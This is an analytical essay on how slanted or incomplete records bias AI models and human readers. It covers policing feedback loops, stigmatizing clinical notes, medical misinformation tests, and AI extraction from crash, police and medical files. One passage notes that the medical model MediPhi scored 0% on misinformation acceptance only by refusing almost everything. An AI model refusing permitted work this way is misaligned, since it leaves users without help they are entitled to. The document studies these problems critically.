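A model's output can also change the records that developers use to train its successor. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the north has 60 patrols and the south has 40, and each patrol records five offences a month. The records show 300 offences in the north and 200 in the south. If a model assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it sends 60 and 40 again, and the error persists without growing. If the department instead moves ten patrols each month to the district with more recorded crime, the north has 70 the next month and 80 the month after, and each move seems justified because the north keeps recording more crime.

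Both versions assume that more patrols produce more records, that the next model learns mainly from those records, and that the patrols don't prevent much crime. Reports from residents would weaken the loop, because people call the police about burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite some evidence for the first assumption, a Seattle study in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. That study concerns human decisions about where to send police, so it supports one link in the loop but doesn't show a model completing it.

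Health care could have a similar loop. A patient with low past costs gets a low score and no extra help, continues to see doctors rarely, and has low costs again the next year. But untreated illness can also lead to an expensive emergency, which would raise the patient's score and break the loop.

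## Experiments that change the wording or content of a record

Slanted records can bias a model during training, and they can also influence a trained model or a person that reads them. To measure this second effect, researchers write two records of the same patient or event that differ in wording or in a fact, then compare the decisions of the people or models that read them.

The experiments have to include people as well as models. If a model recommends less treatment after reading a hostile note, it has passed on the writer's bias. To show that the model has amplified that bias, researchers would also have to show that the same note changes a doctor's recommendation less.

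### Doctors and a harsher note

In 2018, researchers at a large urban teaching hospital in the United States published an experiment with 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Participants were randomly assigned to read either a neutral note or a version with about 20 changes based on real medical records. Both notes described the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man who came to the emergency department in severe pain from sickle cell disease. In the changed version, the phrase "still has 10/10 pain" became "insisting" that his pain was 10/10, and the note included that his girlfriend had her shoes on the bed and wanted a bus token.

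Readers of the harsher note rated the patient 20.3 on an attitude scale from 7 to 35, while readers of the neutral note rated him 25.1. Residents also chose weaker pain treatment after reading the harsher note, scoring 4.7 instead of 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. The wording therefore shifted attitude scores by 17% of their scale's range and treatment scores by 12% of theirs.

More than half of the readers who got the harsher note thought its author viewed the patient negatively, and many could point to the phrases that gave that impression. The harsher note still affected treatment on average.

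A later experiment found a smaller effect. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, gave 366 medical students in the Chicago area a case of opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only about 1.3% of the variation in their choices, compared with 3.3% for the amount of teaching they had received about addiction. That teaching was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

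Both experiments suggest that slanted wording has a modest effect on human readers. But they used trainees and invented patients, so they don't show how an experienced doctor would react with the patient in the room.

### The knife in the report

Researchers can also give readers of a police report better evidence and test whether it corrects the record. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, used six minutes of real body-camera footage in which an officer tries to remove a drunk young man from a hotel and then beats him with a baton. The officer's report claimed the man had struck him, which the footage does not show. The researchers added another false detail, that the man was carrying a knife. None of the 43 other people who were shown only the footage saw a knife.

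The researchers ran the experiment online, first with 408 people and then with 947. Participants read the report, watched the footage, or did both, and then answered six multiple-choice questions about what had happened. Each question offered at least one answer based on the officer's unsupported claims.

| What participants saw | Answers based on unsupported claims, out of six: first experiment | Second experiment |
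|---|---|---|
| Report only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Footage only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Report, then footage | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Footage, then report | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Adding the footage removed only a third to a half of the report's effect. In the second experiment, people who saw both the report and the footage rated them as fairly consistent with each other, at 3.8 out of 5. People who identified more strongly with the police relied more on the officer's claims.

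Nobody had told the participants that the report contained errors, and some may have reasoned that the camera had missed the knife. Jones and colleagues asked for explanations, such as why the officer might have been afraid, rather than what participants remembered seeing. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a false memory from trust in the officer. Either way, the false detail persisted even though readers had six minutes of video that didn't support it. Someone who uses a database extracted from police reports usually has no video.

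### Telling readers about a conflict

A simple remedy is to tell readers that the sources disagree. Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025), in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*, had 1,372 people read a fictional report in which an officer who had shot a man in the leg said he had seen a knife. They showed participants no body-camera footage, but told some that the knife was visible in it and others that it wasn't.

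People who heard that the footage and the report agreed trusted the footage 0.4 points more than the report on a seven-point scale. Among people who heard that the two conflicted, the gap was 2.2 points. The share who thought the officer should be found guilty if tried was 18% in the first group and 46% in the second. The paper also reports a 79% probability of a guilty judgement, but that figure comes from treating an odds ratio of 3.86 as odds of 3.86 to 1, so 46% is the figure to use.

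When asked to rank possible reasons for the conflict in the evidence, 52% of readers gave the top rank to the explanation that the officer thought he saw a knife, and 48% ranked lying last. A note about conflicting evidence can therefore make people more careful about a record without persuading them that its author is dishonest.

In a second experiment, 208 people read the hotel report and watched the footage. Being told that the two conflicted still lowered their trust in the report, but it had no detectable effect on whether they wanted the officer charged or found guilty. Perhaps they had already made up their minds from watching the beating. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a baton may also have seemed less serious than a gun.

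Neither experiment included a group that heard nothing about consistency, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the warning and how much from reassuring the other group that the sources agreed.

How software presents a judgement can also affect what people decide. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam et al., 2022), 954 people, including 438 clinicians, decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. A biased output may therefore do less harm if it leaves the reader to decide what to do.

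### Nine models and four patients

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether slanted notes affect models the way they affect doctors. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.0. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four stigmatized conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity (in a patient with knee pain), liver cirrhosis, and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm.

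For each note, the researchers prepared 21 stigmatizing replacements. Seven expressed doubt about what the patient said, seven blamed him and seven maligned his character. The researchers tested mixtures of 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 replacements, and sets of 1, 4 or 7 of each kind alone. With the neutral note, that made 15 versions of each case.

The researchers then made 128 copies of each version with different names, ages, genders and races. All the sickle cell patients were Black, so their copies varied in sexual orientation instead of race. Each model received 1,920 different notes for each condition, or 7,680 in total.

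The prompt gave the model the role of a clinician and offered four choices. The least responsive choice scored 0, the two intermediate choices 50 each, and the most comprehensive 100. For knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, ordering an MRI scan or referring the patient to a surgeon scored 50, and doing both scored 100. The models also completed a ten-item questionnaire about their attitude to the patient, including how much they liked him and how likely he was to exaggerate.

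All nine models tended to recommend less intensive treatment when given stigmatizing notes. A single replacement produced a statistically significant shift, and more replacements produced larger shifts. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment the most, while language expressing blame lowered attitude scores the most. The effect on treatment was largest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Qwen and DeepSeek changed their treatment choices the most and GLM the least. Some models' treatment choices changed little in some conditions, but attitude scores fell for every model in every condition.

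The result for a single phrase matters most in practice, because few of the admission notes that Himmelstein and colleagues searched contained any stigmatizing words, and a note with 21 examples must be very rare. Huang and colleagues chose the phrases at random, so their result doesn't show which ones a hospital should worry about.

The 128 copies also make the results look more precise than they are. They are more like one note with the patient's details changed than 128 different notes, and the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. The evidence about wording therefore comes from four cases. The answers of nine models from American and Chinese companies shifted in the same direction, which is more convincing than the significance tests.

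The researchers ranked the options by how intensive they were and how far they met the patient's wishes, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better care. A patient with knee pain may want both an MRI scan and an appointment with a surgeon without needing either. But if two notes differ only in tone, the patient's condition can't explain a difference in treatment.

### Tone or information

Huang and colleagues kept vital signs and laboratory results identical, but several of the paired passages contain different information, so the notes may have differed in more than tone.

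| Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | What differs besides tone |
|---|---|---|
| "about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "in our ED frequently" | The number of crises |
| "did not have time to attend" an exercise class | "no-showed" | The reason |
| "Range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "Poor effort with range of motion testing" | The finding of the examination |
| "eager to try pregabalin" so that he can exercise | "refuses to try an exercise program" without medication | His willingness to exercise |
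| "has remained abstinent from alcohol" | "claims to have remained abstinent" | Whether the author vouches for it |

In the knee examination, for example, discomfort that limits movement suggests a problem with the joint, while poor effort suggests that the test revealed little. A doctor could reasonably order a scan after the first finding and wait after the second. The neutral notes are also somewhat slanted, since they describe the fibromyalgia patient as "understandably frustrated".

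Removing phrases that express doubt can also remove information about the source of a claim. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient takes 100 mg of OxyContin twice a day, while in the stigmatizing note he "reportedly" takes it. If the patient is the only source for the dose, the neutral version presents his account as established fact. A reader isn't necessarily prejudiced for giving less weight to a patient's unconfirmed statement than to a fact the doctor vouches for.

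An experiment with three versions of a note could separate the effect of attribution from that of suspicion. The versions would read "he takes", "he says he takes", and "he claims he takes". Any difference in how models respond to the first two would come from attribution, and any difference between the last two from suspicion. If models react to "says" as they do to "claims", an extracted database that preserves attribution could put patients at a disadvantage.

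A difference in information probably can't explain the whole effect. Both versions of the sickle cell note list the same large daily dose of OxyContin, and people who regularly take opioids often need higher doses for relief, so calling the patient "narcotic dependent" gives a doctor no good reason to choose a weaker painkiller.

### Do models exaggerate human bias?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models "inherit and exacerbate human cognitive biases". Their results support "inherit" better than "exacerbate", because they didn't test any people for comparison.

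Their sickle cell case allows a rough comparison with the 2018 experiment. The two stigmatizing notes share much of their wording, and both experiments offered a choice between the same drugs at the same doses. But the 2018 researchers combined residents' answers to two treatment questions into one score, while Huang and colleagues scored a single choice on a different scale. Stigmatizing language also changed the models' treatment choices less for sickle cell disease than for any other condition tested. A fair test would give doctors and models the same notes and questions and score their answers the same way.

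The fall in attitude scores is even harder to compare. One questionnaire item covers how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, so a model that has read "noncompliant" can give a worse answer simply by using the information in the note. Huang and colleagues infer that the model's internal representation of the patient has deteriorated, but they measured only its answers to the questionnaire.

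A single model that reads every patient's notes could do more harm than doctors, even if each note influenced the model and the doctors equally. This is because doctors differ in how much a hostile phrase influences them, and they can question and examine the patient. The experiment provides no evidence on how much more harm the model could do.

### Race and wording

The stigmatizing phrases affected the models far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the main source of unfairness in medical AI is moving from explicit demographic labels to the language of the notes.

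The comparison is uneven because changing a patient's race took one word, while the stigmatizing versions changed up to 21 passages. Race and wording are also correlated in real records. Beach and colleagues found that clinicians question the credibility of Black patients more often. A model that ignored the word "Black" could therefore still recommend less treatment for Black patients.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and trained an earlier generation of models to identify the patients' race from what remained. The models could do this, but human experts reading the same notes could not. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced racial bias in treatment decisions. Removing or swapping demographic words is therefore a weak test of fairness, because it doesn't test the effect of everything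 else in the notes that varies with race.

### Thinking longer and rewriting the note

For each condition, Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies on the model whose treatment choices had changed most: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia.

In the main experiment, the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the lowest level available. When they turned it up, the bias shrank but didn't disappear. The benefit faded as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew, and in the cirrhosis case it almost vanished at the highest numbers. A hospital that leaves reasoning on might therefore see smaller effects than the main results show, but how much smaller is uncertain because the researchers tested only one model per condition.

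In the other remedy, the model rewrote the note in neutral language and then decided from the rewritten version. This helped less than reasoning did. Neither method improved the attitude scores much.

The researchers conclude that models have trouble recognising stigmatizing language even though it influences them. That may be true, although other teams, including Chen and colleagues, use language models to detect such wording. The rewriting instructions suggest another explanation, because they told the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. A model that follows them can replace "no-showed" with "missed", but it can't restore the fact that the patient lacked time or change "frequently" back to 8 to 10 crises a year, because the stigmatizing note doesn't contain those details.

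Clinical experts could distinguish between these explanations by reading the rewritten notes. If hostile phrases remained, the model had failed to recognise or remove them. If the phrases were gone but treatment was still less intensive than after the original neutral note, missing information would be the more likely cause.

Rewriting also has a drawback that the experiment didn't measure. Many of the trainee doctors in 2018 could tell from the harsher note that its author disliked the patient. A polite rewrite would remove that clue while keeping the omissions, so later readers would have less reason to doubt the record.

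### False advice in discharge notes

Records can also contain statements that are medically wrong. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether models detect them in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Doctors inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. One was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, which could delay emergency treatment.

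The comparison texts were 140 pieces of misinformation from online forums and a set of short invented cases that doctors had validated. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* explains that the basic prompt asked models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. A model that accepted a false claim had therefore missed an error it was asked to find. The experiment did not test whether models would repeat the advice in an ordinary summary without being asked to check it.

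HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 basic prompts, or 31.7%. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media posts. The overall rate depends on how many prompts came from each source, so the separate rates are more useful. The full experiment covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, although Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, describes only nine models and over a million prompts.

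The models' acceptance rates differed widely. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports a rate of 10.6% for GPT-4o, the most robust model. The small model Gemma-3-4B-it accepted 63.6%, according to HCPLive. The medical model MediPhi had a rate of 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Special training on medical text did not reliably help.

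These results are more informative about small models and older ones, such as GPT-4o (2024), than about the best current systems. The differences by size suggest that larger models would make fewer of these mistakes, but some smaller models also did well, so a hospital would need to test the model it plans to use.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, said that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't prove that, because the false claims were different. The forum myths included rectal garlic, which is easier to recognise as nonsense than advice to avoid citrus fruit before a laboratory test. The models' training data may also have included many online refutations of popular myths. And a discharge note contains a lot of correct text around a single false sentence. Models seldom accepted the false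 claims in the invented cases, which also used clinical language, and this suggests that clinical style alone isn't the explanation. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same false claim into a discharge note and a forum post of similar length.

Changing the prompt provides better evidence because the claim stays the same. Models were more likely to accept a statement when told that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but telling them that many people supported it lowered acceptance to 11.9%. The models therefore responded to claimed authority, even though no evidence accompanied it.

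### Warnings in the prompt

A warning can reduce such errors. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), an earlier study led by Omar, tested six models on 300 short cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent disease or laboratory test. Without safeguards, the worst model elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases, as Medical Economics (2025) reports. A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Making the models' word choices less random brought no significant improvement.

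Other researchers have had more success when the false premise is in the user's request. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes prompts that gave models permission to refuse and told them to recall the relevant medical facts first. With both instructions, GPT models refused to produce the misinformation and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. Further training raised the refusal rate to 99–100% in two models without worsening their performance on ten tests of general and biomedical knowledge.

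Researchers are still working on newer models and prompts. On October 8, 2026, Mount Sinai announced a study and stated in the headline that safety prompts "can help" models make safer clinical choices.

These prompts help most when general knowledge is enough to expose the mistake, as with a claim that cold milk treats internal bleeding or a mention of a disease that doesn't exist. General knowledge can't establish whether a driver was going 30 mph or whether a patient missed an appointment because the clinic had cancelled it. A prompt to be careful might lead a model to attribute such claims to their source, but none of these experiments tested that.

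### Beliefs and lost qualifications

To preserve attribution, a model has to distinguish what a person believes from what is true. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested this in 24 models with 13,000 questions. When users stated a false belief and then asked what they believed, models often failed to acknowledge it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% with true beliefs to 64.4% with false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

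The newer models in the study correctly answered 95% of questions about other people's false beliefs, compared with 62.6% when the false belief was the user's own. The 95% figure is more relevant to institutional records, which mostly contain statements about a third person, such as "driver stated" or "patient believes". But the study's questions were directly about the belief. If a model is prompted only for the car's speed, it has no reason to mention whose estimate it is, even if it can distinguish a belief from a fact.

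Summaries can drop the limits on a claim as well as its source. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A typical error would be turning "the treatment was effective in this trial" into "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models overgeneralised even when prompted for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

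Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with human writers, and the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for models. This is direct evidence that models can make wording firmer than people do. Huang's experiment couldn't provide such evidence about treatment decisions. However, Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of scientific articles. An equivalent test for institutional records would have clerks and models summarise the same police reports, then compare how often each left out "driver stated".

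## AI extraction from real crash, police and medical files

Researchers, journalists and government agencies already use AI to read real crash reports, police files and hospital notes. Some test it by comparing its answers with the codes that officials entered, and others by comparing them with what people find when they read the same document. Both tests measure agreement with the record, so they can't show whether the record describes the event accurately.

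### Always guessing "dry road"

In the Arkansas benchmark, the best of the six models, GPT-5.5 on its "High" setting, matched 38.5% of the codes in the state's fatal-crash database. A program that ignored the narratives and always returned the most common code would have matched 76.5%.

Guessing works so well because most fatal crashes in Arkansas have the same codes. Officials coded 97.9% of them as outside a work zone and 83.9% as on a dry road. The narratives average only 35 words, so many probably leave such details out. Bharati and colleagues told the models to return the code 999 when a narrative didn't settle the question, but they scored 999 as a disagreement whenever the database had a specific answer, which it did for all but 50 of the 25,164 values. Models were therefore nearly always marked wrong for correctly returning 999.

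The models often declined to answer. GPT-5.5 High gave a specific answer 43% of the time, and 89% of those answers matched the database. Claude Fable 5 gave one 29% of the time, and 94.5% of those matched. All six models declined to name the light condition in 99.5% of crashes. A program that can't read would score higher on raw agreement than any of the six, so a developer who chose a system by that measure would choose the program.

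The best model did better than always choosing the most common code on the two attributes that narratives usually describe. It matched 97.5% of the codes for whether a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist was involved, compared with 87.1% for the most common code, and 78.8% of the codes for manner of collision, compared with 54.5%. However, a crude list of keyword rules did almost as well overall on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance (0.264 against 0.275 for the best model). The researchers uploaded the narratives to ordinary chat interfaces a whole year at a time, about 500 per batch, and ran each batch only once. A system that reads one narrative at a time might do better.

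The same officer may have written both the narrative and the codes, so disagreements between the models and the database are more informative than matches. In 1.7% of the crashes, or about 70, all six models gave the same manner of collision and the database had a different one. Checking the full reports for those crashes could reveal coding errors, though the models may also have misread the narratives in the same way.

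Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, measured how much a model's score depends on what its answers are compared with. They used a model to code Texas crash narratives, then compared its answers with the state's coded fields and with 2,416 judgments by human readers who hadn't seen the model's answers. The readers had to report what the narrative said, not what had probably happened. Agreement with the coded fields understated how faithfully the model had read the narratives, typically by 0.26 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the low Arkansas scores may therefore reflect differences between narratives and codes rather than misreading.

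### Alcohol in the narrative but not in the code

Researchers in Iowa treated such differences as possible errors in the database. In *Unlocking Insights Addressing Alcohol Inference Mismatch through Database-Narrative Alignment*, Bhagat, Kandiboina and colleagues (2025) looked for crashes that officers had coded as not involving alcohol although the narrative suggested otherwise. In one example narrative, a driver smelled of alcohol but nobody tested him.

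Researchers read the narratives of 8,914 crashes to correct their alcohol labels. They used most of these crashes to train BERT, a language model, and then ran it on the narratives of 371,062 crashes from 2016 to 2022. The model identified alcohol involvement in 11,517 crashes. Officers had coded 2,767 of those, or 24%, as not alcohol-related. The share was lowest, at 17%, for fatal crashes, which probably get a more careful investigation.

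The test treated the researchers' own reading of each narrative as the correct answer. The model matched it 98% of the time, but about half of the test narratives mentioned alcohol, compared with roughly 3% of the full set. The model wrongly flagged about 1% of the 902 test narratives that didn't mention alcohol. At that rate, it would raise some 3,600 false alarms among the roughly 360,000 crashes where it should find nothing, which is more than the 2,767 mismatches it reported. The true rate must therefore be lower, but 902 narratives are too few to show how much lower. Reading a few hundred of the reported mismatches would give a much better estimate.

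Some genuine mismatches may not be coding errors either. A narrative can mention a drunk passenger when the driver was sober. Crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were much more likely to be mismatched, and Bhagat and colleagues note that official definitions of an alcohol-related crash generally exclude these road users. An officer who describes a drunk pedestrian but leaves the alcohol field blank may therefore be following the rules.

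The study's figures also show a larger gap in the other direction, which the researchers didn't pursue. Officers coded 15,282 crashes as alcohol-related, but the model found alcohol in the narratives of only 8,750 of them. In the other 6,500 or so, the officer apparently recorded alcohol in the coded field but not in the narrative. That number is rough, because the paper's yearly totals add up to about 6,700 more crashes than its stated sample. But the gap suggests that an agency that replaced the coded field with AI extraction would lose more alcohol cases than it gained, so using both would be safer.

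Human readers are also an imperfect reference. In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning*, Bhagat, Shihab and Wood (2025) picked 100 Iowa narratives for which at least one model disagreed with the official code on whether the crash happened at an intersection. Four experts classified them without seeing the models' answers or the official codes. The best model agreed with one of the experts 73% of the time and with the official codes 58% of the time. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the figures are a poor guide to agreement on ordinary reports. The researchers estimated that 23% of all the state's narratives were significantly ambiguous, with phrases such as "near intersection", so their text may not contain a single correct answer.

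### Pregnancy in five million narratives

Texas crash reports have no field for pregnancy, so officers can record it only in the narrative. Rafe and Das tried to count every mention of pregnancy in 5,018,079 narratives from 2017 to 2025.

A search for 18 words and phrases flagged 6,840 narratives. A model called Jev then answered eight fixed questions about each one, returning only a probability for each permitted answer. It identified a pregnancy in 5,333 narratives. Most of the rejected ones used "expecting" in its ordinary sense, as in a driver expecting traffic to stop.

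To check the model, people read a sample of the narratives flagged by the word search, without seeing the model's answers. When the sample was weighted to represent all the flagged narratives, the model's sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity was 100%. The specificity is less certain than it looks, because the sample contained only 27 narratives without a pregnancy. To find cases the word search had missed, the researchers also ran the model on 499,306 narratives that the search hadn't flagged. It found 45 apparent pregnancies. People read 42 of these and confirmed 14, which implies about 148 missed cases across the state.

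With these corrections, the estimate was 5,467 crashes with a documented pregnancy (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577). Rafe and Das applied the Rogan-Gladen formula only to the flagged narratives, most of which were real cases. If they had applied it to all five million narratives, of which about one in a thousand mentions a pregnancy, a tiny error in the specificity would have greatly distorted the count. The Iowa study has the same problem.

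They also based the count only on whether a pregnancy was present, since models tend to do worse on details. In one medical study they cite, a model agreed with people on 96.0% of yes-or-no judgments about medication errors, but on only 76.5% of the subtypes.

So far, the correct answer was still what the officer had written. Rafe and Das then used birth statistics as an outside comparison, estimating that 4.6% to 5.0% of Texas women aged 15 to 44 were pregnant at any given time. They applied this rate to female drivers in crashes, adjusting for age, and got about 129,300 expected pregnant drivers over the nine years. The narratives documented about 3,600, so the model, although it read them almost perfectly, found about 3% of the pregnancies it would have found if officers had recorded them all.

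The 3% is approximate. The estimate of expected drivers leaves out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, which makes the 3% somewhat too high. It also assumes that pregnant women are in crashes as often as other women of the same age, which may not be true. But neither problem could plausibly explain a 36-fold gap.

### Why "documented" is the right word

Rafe and Das use "documented" throughout to mean that an officer wrote something down, which they call "a fact about the record and not a measurement of prevalence". This wording prevents several mistakes that readers could easily make if a column were headed "pregnant".

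The rate of documented pregnancy fell by about 2.6% a year. Officers may have written about pregnancy less often, or women may have mentioned it less often, so someone who took the figure for the rate of pregnant drivers in crashes might credit a safety campaign for a change in reporting. Rafe and Das point out that Texas law on pregnancy changed substantially during the period, but they don't claim to know the cause of the decline. The rate also differed eightfold among the ten largest counties, from 0.42 per 1,000 female drivers in Hidalgo County to 3.45 in Bexar County, which they suspect partly reflects local reporting habits.

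The wrong word could do the most harm in describing injuries. Officers recorded 73% of the documented pregnant drivers as injured, compared with 20% of other female drivers of similar age. That gap could easily mislead a reader into thinking pregnancy makes a crash far more dangerous, because an officer has more reason to ask about pregnancy, or to write it down, when a woman is hurt and an ambulance is on its way.

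Rafe and Das tested how much undocumented pregnancies could affect the results. Drivers with a documented pregnancy had 1.62 times the odds of being in a serious or fatal crash, but the comparison group included all the pregnant women whose pregnancy nobody recorded. When the researchers varied their assumptions about how often officers document pregnancy in minor and serious crashes, the odds ratio ranged from 0.03 to 88. The data are therefore compatible with pregnant drivers having far fewer or far more serious crashes than other women, and the researchers decline to draw a conclusion.

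None of the model's eight questions covers who said the woman was pregnant. The officer may have heard it from her, a passenger or a paramedic, and in some narratives the officer only suspected it. A question about the source would have added little work, since Jev had already read each flagged narrative. For future crashes, Rafe and Das recommend a pregnancy checkbox on the form, which would prompt officers to ask.

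### California's police files

In 2018, California's Right to Know Act gave the public access to many police files on shootings, other serious uses of force and certain kinds of misconduct. Journalists have since requested these files from nearly 700 agencies, and in August 2025 they and researchers at Berkeley and Stanford published about 1.5 million pages in a searchable database, the Police Records Access Project. It contains about 12,000 use-of-force cases and more than 2,000 misconduct cases, according to *Police Records Access Project*, the Online News Association's page on the project's award nomination.

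The files arrived as a jumble of investigative reports, autopsies, interview transcripts and other documents. Language models help group documents about the same incident, find its date and classify it as a shooting, another use of force or misconduct. They also flag private details, such as Social Security numbers, so that the project can withhold those files. Journalists also wanted other details, and *LLM-Powered Proactive Data Systems* (2025), a paper by computer scientists working on the project, mentions dozens of fields of interest, including batons, police dogs and drug use.

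*DocETL* (2024) describes an early trial of a pipeline that combined such details from 227 of the documents to list each officer who had exhibited misconduct and summarise what the officer had done. The first version was very inaccurate because it treated different spellings of a name as different officers. The pipeline identified misconduct using a definition that the project's engineers and journalists had written into the prompt.

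The public database instead relies on the agencies' own conclusions. A case counts as misconduct if an agency sustained a finding against an officer. Staff tested the models on a sample of cases from every year and every type of agency, and read every case the models classified as misconduct.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that worked on the database, explains what these checks measure in *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025). In it, the data scientist Tarak Shah calls the staff's reading of the documents the "ground truth" and lists four kinds of accuracy: whether the output is complete, is relevant, adds nothing to the source, and classifies the source correctly. All four measure how well the output matches the document. The team also put precision before recall, meaning it would rather miss a misconduct case than label one wrongly. That is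 sensible when officers' names are involved, but a case the models overlooked would get no human review unless it happened to be in the sample.

The project's one check from outside the files is to compare them with state Department of Justice databases of force, deaths in custody and sustained complaints, and ask agencies for missing cases. Editors at KQED, a public broadcaster that helped lead the work, write in Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records* that this has turned up thousands of additional cases. This record linkage is useful, but the agencies also supply the state's data, so an incident that an agency never reported to anyone would remain hidden.

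### Does the police account stay marked as one?

A search of the database returns only documents that contain the user's exact words, and the user can open the original file and see who wrote it. The site tells users to read the documents before drawing conclusions. LAist, one of the outlets that host the database, warns that an officer named in it wasn't necessarily involved in force or misconduct.

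The models influence what people read first. Officers list their standard equipment in nearly every report, so a search for "pepper spray" finds many incidents in which nobody used it. To fix this, the team ranks the results using AI-written summaries of each case. This probably helps most users. But if an officer plays down the use of pepper spray in a report, the summary may do the same, and the case will appear further down the list.

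Attribution is most at risk in the labels. The *Los Angeles Times* version of the Police Records Access Project describes officers as having "committed misconduct" when an agency found that they violated policy. "Agency found misconduct" would be almost as short and would show readers whose conclusion it was. The label is probably right in most cases, since an agency has little reason to invent findings against its own officers. The greater danger is taking the label's absence as a sign of good conduct. In New York, supervisors judged far fewer stops unlawful than outside reviewers did. Similarly, a California department that rarely upholds complaints would have few misconduct cases in the database and might look better than a stricter department whose officers behaved the same way.

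The project also doesn't yet process audio or video. Agencies have released body-camera footage, but users can't search it alongside the text, so the easiest evidence to find is often what police wrote. The newest case in the collection dates from September 2024, according to AM 1380 The Answer's *California spent millions on a police transparency website*. The College Fix's *California stops funding UC Berkeley’s police transparency website* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the state's finance department said it had understood that the running costs, about $1.5 million a year, would be covered without state money.

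### Finding what the categories hide

AI can also recover information that official categories leave out. In Chicago, the Invisible Institute, a nonprofit newsroom, worked with HRDAG on complaints against police officers. HRDAG explains that official coding sometimes hides sexual misconduct by police. For example, a woman might complain that officers searched her home illegally and that one of them groped her. If the complaint system allows only one main category and a clerk chooses "illegal search", her complaint will be left out of a count of sexual misconduct.

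Volunteers read and labelled some of the complaints, and the team used their labels to train a model that searched the rest. Human readings again served as the correct answers, but these readers were looking for something the official categories had not captured. Reporters later used the tool to find complaints about how police had handled missing-person cases.

Domestic abuse raises a similar problem in England and Wales, where police record the underlying offence, such as assault, and add a flag if it was domestic. If an officer forgets the flag, the offence looks like any other assault in the statistics, even if the free text describes an attack by a husband. Health records have the same kind of gap. Researchers at King's College London trained a language model to find mentions of violence, including domestic violence, in mental health notes and to classify the patient as a victim, perpetrator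 or witness.

These projects show that extraction can work against an institution's viewpoint as well as reproduce it, but their output still needs attribution. A complaint is an allegation, and a model that turns "she says he groped her" into "sexual assault by officer" presents the complainant's account as fact, just as "speed = 30" did with the driver's. "Alleged sexual assault, from complaint" would recover the buried case without implying that the allegation had been proven.

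### Reports that software helped to write

Some of the records that AI will read are partly written by AI. In 2024 Axon, a large American maker of body cameras, launched Draft One, which transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft police report. The officer fills in marked gaps, adds anything the microphone missed, corrects mistakes and signs the report.

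At launch, the software used only the audio, which makes spoken words more prominent than silent actions. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", the words enter the transcript whether or not anyone is resisting. If a person raises his hands without speaking, the report omits it unless the officer adds it. Background sound can also enter the report. Police in Heber City, Utah, found that a Disney film playing in the background had caused an AI-drafted report to say an officer turned into a frog. Anyone would notice that error, but dialogue from a more realistic television drama might go unnoticed.

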